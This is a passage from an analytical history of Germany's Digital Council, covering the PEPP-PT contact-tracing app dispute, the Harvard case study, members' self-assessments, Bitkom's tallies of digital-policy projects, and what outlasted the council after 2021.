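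Boos answered in the European Science-Media Hub interview, given on the day of the academics' letter. He called DP3T "a good technology" and said that both designs protected privacy. For him, the question was whether people trusted their government to hold the data, and he said each country should decide that for itself. He preferred the central design because epidemiologists had told him it was easier to adjust quickly, and because he thought countries could introduce it sooner. He found the public debate "very harmful".

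Boos's description of the central design as completely anonymous is hard to reconcile with what Kobeissi found. He was right that the dispute was mainly about trust, but the critics said the same, and his own project had just given them reasons for distrust. His offer to let countries choose a design freely was hardly credible while one of the options was being removed from the website. In the interview, he also did not address the complaint about secrecy. One signatory of the letter, quoted in Science Media Center's *Offener Brief zu Kontaktverfolgungs-Apps beim Coronavirus*, considered openness the most important point and the choice between central and decentralized designs less decisive in Germany.

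Boos had a better argument about Apple and Google. Tracing apps needed their help to use Bluetooth while the phone was locked, and the two companies supported only decentralized designs. He asked what gave a company the right to make that choice "for the entire world". Marsch and Steinbeis (2020) also discussed, in the legal podcast *Corona Constitutional #17*, whether fundamental rights were really safer with Google and Apple than with the state. Boos's objection fitted the worry about powerful platforms that he had voiced in March 2018.

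On Friday 24 April the government still supported PEPP-PT's central design, but on Sunday it gave way to the companies, and Braun and Spahn announced a "strongly decentralised" app. A senior government source told Busvine and Rinke of Reuters that there was no alternative because Apple had refused to change the iPhone's settings. Collaborators had already been leaving PEPP-PT. On Saturday, Fraunhofer HHI learned that it was off the project. Wiegand, who had started PEPP-PT with Boos, wrote to colleagues that it had made "a series of grave errors" in communication. Germany's Corona-Warn-App came out in June with the decentralized design.

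Boos told Innovators Magazine that he was still looking for ways to use technology so that governments could prevent exponential spread with fewer restrictions. In a later lecture, he said that "full transparency and maximum data protection" were compatible. DAI Heidelberg's announcement of the lecture, *Chris Boos*, included his council title.

There is no evidence that the Digital Council started PEPP-PT, advised on it or endorsed it. Boos did not mention the council in his account of how the project began, although the interviewer had introduced him as a member. He knew Braun, whose office supported the council and who announced the government's change of course. That acquaintance may have helped interest the government in PEPP-PT, but this is a guess, and the Robert Koch Institute's early involvement could explain the interest just as well.

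## Judgements of the council at its end in 2021 and since

Most of the praise for the council comes from its members and officials who worked with it. Outside critics were much harsher in 2021, but they were writing about German digital policy as a whole, and some did not mention the council.

### The Harvard case study

The council informally invited the Harvard researchers, Budish and colleagues, to write about it, and they took no funding for the work. They interviewed members and a few government officials, some individually and some in groups, and asked what the council had achieved, which expectations it had not met and what they would do differently. They then summarized the answers without saying which they thought were right. Gasser's experience as a council member influenced parts of the research design.

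The researchers disclose all this and warn that they have not written an impartial assessment, which they say should give priority to interviews with people who were not part of the council. But in their introduction they state as fact that the council had "a significant impact" on the government's digital policies, which is what an impartial assessment would have to find out. They also argue that an outside assessment would give other governments "scant additional guidance", because so much depended on German circumstances. That is hard to accept, since a government thinking of copying the council would surely want to know first whether it had worked.

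In interviews, officials credited the council with the spread of agile working and the move away from paper. Members stressed two other effects. They thought their training had given senior officials digital skills to use in their own ministries, and that the council had raised subjects that would not otherwise have reached that level of government. One member said the council had opened the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians are willing to consider, on issues like data literacy.

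The officials' testimony is a bit more credible than the members', since the officials were not praising their own work. But the Chancellery had chosen the council and, according to the study, felt that it owned the council, so its officials were not neutral either. Budish and colleagues call all four effects "measurable", which is odd, because the members had tried to find measures for their work and given up.

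The interviewees acknowledged the council's limits, including its lack of formal authority and its dependence on the ministries' own reports. The ministries' scepticism eased only as officials saw that the members were not pursuing their own agendas. The council also had only about two and a half years to work, and one official wished it had been given a full legislative term, because the members first had to learn how the ministries dealt with one another. By the time the members' work began to spread, their attention was elsewhere and the pandemic had changed the government's priorities.

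In the group interviews, some members were visibly surprised to hear about effects they had set off. This could mean that the council achieved more than its members knew, but it also means that they had not followed what became of their advice. An official who attributes a change to a conversation two years earlier can also easily be wrong.

The interviewees agreed most about Suder. They described her as a coach who let the others reach their own decisions, and one official called her the "most important part" of the council.

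### Madisch and Kaiser in the government's podcast

In May 2021, two members assessed the council's work on the German government's podcast. Madisch, who had joined as a sceptic, said the government had always listened well and that he was very satisfied with the outcome. He thought the state could and should work faster, but had learned from Gasser that some slowness was useful because 80 million people relied on the state and needed time to get used to changes.

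Kaiser said the government had naturally not done everything the council recommended, but that more had happened than she expected. Her two examples were the founding of DigitalService4Germany and the workshops for state secretaries, which the council had proposed at its first session. She was also applying for a childcare voucher at the time. She had filled in the form online, but then had to print and post it, and nothing happened after that.

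Madisch and Kaiser both blamed Germany's slow progress mainly on attitudes. Madisch said the country had no culture of failure. Kaiser described someone who objected to booking doctors' appointments online because old people could not use the system, although they could still have telephoned.

Madisch hoped that in ten years people would say the council had laid the foundations for much of Germany's digitalization. He compared the process to an exponential curve, which rises slowly at first. He may turn out to be right, but a failing reform can also show little early progress, so the comparison did not help to judge the council in 2021. When the host asked whether the country needed a new council afterwards, Madisch said only that the government should consider its options.

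The government was unlikely to publish harsh criticism of its own advisers, and Kaiser sat on the supervisory board of DigitalService4Germany, so she was partly judging her own work. Her account is more useful as evidence of who did what. She said that one or two members took on each project, that Parycek drove the work on the registers, and that she and Madisch supported DigitalService4Germany. Boos therefore probably had no leading part in either of the two projects that Kaiser and Madisch cited as successes. Neither mentioned him, and Kaiser did not say who had worked on data or AI.

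### Outside verdicts on digital policy

On 22 July 2021, Bitkom, the industry association that had welcomed the council in 2018, reported that the government had completed 64 of the 135 digital projects in the coalition agreement and partly completed 47. The other 24 had failed or not got far enough. Bitkom (2021) called this a respectable result but no breakthrough, except in individual areas such as health. Its president, Achim Berg, thought the pandemic had probably done more for digitalization than the federal and state governments.

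The association's own staff chose and graded the projects, and they left out promises that were too vague to check. Their list, Bitkom's *Digitalpolitische Projekte im Koalitionsvertrag 2018* (2021), makes it possible to look separately at subjects close to the council's work:

| Subject | Projects | Completed | Partly completed | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital administration | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
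| Work | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Education | 14 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Start-ups | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All subjects in the list | 135 | 64 | 47 | 24 |

Bitkom counted two projects in digital administration as completed. One was the appointment of the Digital Council, so its completion is no evidence that the council was useful. The other was strengthening IT skills in the administration, which Bitkom considered done because the new digital academy existed. Register modernization was only partly complete. The law was in place, but citizens still could not rely on having to give their data to the state only once. Electronic files were not yet in use throughout the federal administration, so the move away from paper that one official credited to the council was incomplete.

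Bitkom thought German AI research was good but not among the world's leaders. It also marked the legal framework for autonomous driving as partly complete, because the new law left questions about data protection and safety open. Boos recommended a focus on autonomous driving in July 2019, more than a year after the coalition had agreed on that framework, so the plan cannot have come from him.

The government's own figures were more favourable. In June 2021, the Bundesregierung (2021) counted 688 steps in its digital strategy, of which 43 per cent were finished and 46 per cent under way, so more than half of the steps it counted as progress were unfinished. In the same month it told parliament that finished and current steps together made up over 90 per cent.

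In that answer to parliament, the federal government confirmed the council's influence on the working group on staffing, but not on the council's better-known projects. It listed the data strategy, DigitalService4Germany and the register law as successes of the Chancellery under Helge Braun without mentioning the council. But the Greens had asked what Braun was responsible for, so the omission is not a denial of the council's influence.

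The political scientist Heumann (2021) went further than Bitkom. In *Scheinlösung Digitalministerium*, a paper for the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, he called the record in digital policy "miserable". He blamed structures more than individual people or programmes. He wrote that ministries behaved like fortresses and shut out outside expertise. His worst example was the interior ministry, which in December 2020 gave associations and civil society 28 hours to comment on a draft law of more than 100 pages.

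Heumann did not name the council, although its purpose was to bring outside expertise into government. He may have thought it unimportant, or it may have worked too quietly to leave much to discuss. He did approve of some things connected with it, calling the digital academy an important step and praising the government's in-house software unit for offering IT specialists competitive salaries. His diagnosis was also close to the council's, since he wanted the state to become a "learning organization" with more digital skills and new ways of working. But if he was right that government had hardly changed how it worked, the council's training had not yet had much effect.

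In *Verschenkte Jahre*, the journalist Dachwitz (2021) reviewed Merkel's 16 years as chancellor and concluded that she was leaving digital policy in ruins. He noted that she had set up numerous advisory bodies but did not name the council. In his view, she lacked the will to shape digital policy and listened too much to lobbyists from business and the security services, while civil society struggled to be heard. His criticism resembles the 2018 objections to the council's membership, but he was describing her government in general.

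He made a partial exception for data policy, which he thought the Chancellery had become more realistic about in Merkel's last term. He mainly credited Braun, but also pointed to the Data Ethics Commission, which had urged a change of course. According to the Harvard study, however, it was the council that drew attention to data. The two accounts are compatible, because Braun's office worked with the council and could have taken ideas from both bodies.

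### Why the national results do not settle the matter

German digital policy could have done badly even with excellent advice from the council. Broadband and IT security make up a large part of Dachwitz's case against Merkel, and the council's bylaws excluded both. Many other projects depended on the federal states, and a council that advised federal ministers could do little to secure their cooperation. Berg said that almost nothing progressed without it. The government had set aside €3.5 billion for digital schools in that legislative term, for example, but only about €112 million had been paid out by the end of 2020.

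Good results would not prove much about the council's influence either. Start-ups were one of the council's six areas, and the government completed six of its eight projects for them. But Bitkom bases these grades on tax relief, new investment funds and the continuation of older programmes, and there is no evidence that the council contributed to any of them.

Judging the council's influence requires knowing what the government would have done without it. The register law comes closest to allowing this comparison, because earlier attempts without the council had failed. But the pandemic could also explain why this attempt succeeded, since it had made the weaknesses of German administration obvious. The council's papers and interviews with sceptical ministry officials would be better evidence of its influence than any national count.

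However, the poor results count against the larger claims. If the council had changed how the ministries worked, some of that change should have been visible in the administration's projects after a few years.

### What lasted after 2021

DigitalService4Germany was the most visible project that council members had helped with. By June 2021 two of its four software projects were in use, including the tax website for pensioners, which went online on 31 May. The unit had hired 25 people from 489 applications since its founding, and planned to have 37 product developers by the end of the year, about twice as many as in June. It outlived Merkel's government and shortened its name to DigitalService. Its management report for 2021, *Lagebericht 2021*, described the federal administration as its direct customer and the country's citizens as the people it worked for. The unit's survival is probably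 the members' best claim to a lasting result, although the credit for its later work belongs mainly to its staff.

Register modernization has been much slower. Reviewing the legislative term from 2021 to 2025, Bitkom found hardly any progress towards letting citizens give their data only once. The work is divided among the federal government, 16 states and 11,000 municipalities. After the law was passed, the authorities still had to connect their registers without the council's help.

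The next government, under Olaf Scholz, wrote a new digital strategy and in 2022 set up an advisory board for it. Unlike the council, this board published its criticism, in a final report written with DigitalService. According to Bitkom, the board objected that the strategy was a collection of 146 measures with no guiding goal. The board and DigitalService wanted a central body with its own digital budget to steer the work. They also wanted ministries to concentrate on political direction and leave implementation to specialist organizations. DigitalService is such an organization, so it stood to gain from this advice.

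Heise online's *Insider criticism* reported that the last recommendation rested on a finding by the board and DigitalService that the ministries did not have enough expertise in IT, project management and agile methods. This is awkward for the council, because agile working was the first of the four effects that participants had claimed in 2021. A few workshops could never have supplied the specialists that the ministries lacked, but the finding adds to the doubt about how far the new vocabulary had changed the ministries' work.

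Bitkom's *Monitor Digitalpolitik* counted again in February 2025. The Scholz government had completed 126 of 334 projects, or 38 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Merkel's last government. This gap does not show that the council made a difference, because the second count also covered projects from the digital strategy, and the Scholz coalition had broken up before the end of its term.

In 2025, Friedrich Merz's government created a Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernization, led by Karsten Wildberger. There is no evidence that the idea came from the council. The FDP had called for a digital ministry in October 2019, the candidates to lead Merkel's party later supported one, and Bitkom made it a main demand in July 2021. Heumann had opposed the idea in his 2021 paper, arguing that a new ministry would work within the same structures as the old ones.

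It is too early to say whether he was right. When members of parliament asked how the new ministry had affected the steering of the digital strategy, the federal government replied that it had no assessment because it was not continuing the previous government's strategy. Heise online's *Missing Link* reviewed the ministry's first year and described the ministry as a "state product agency" that had yet to shape digital policy.
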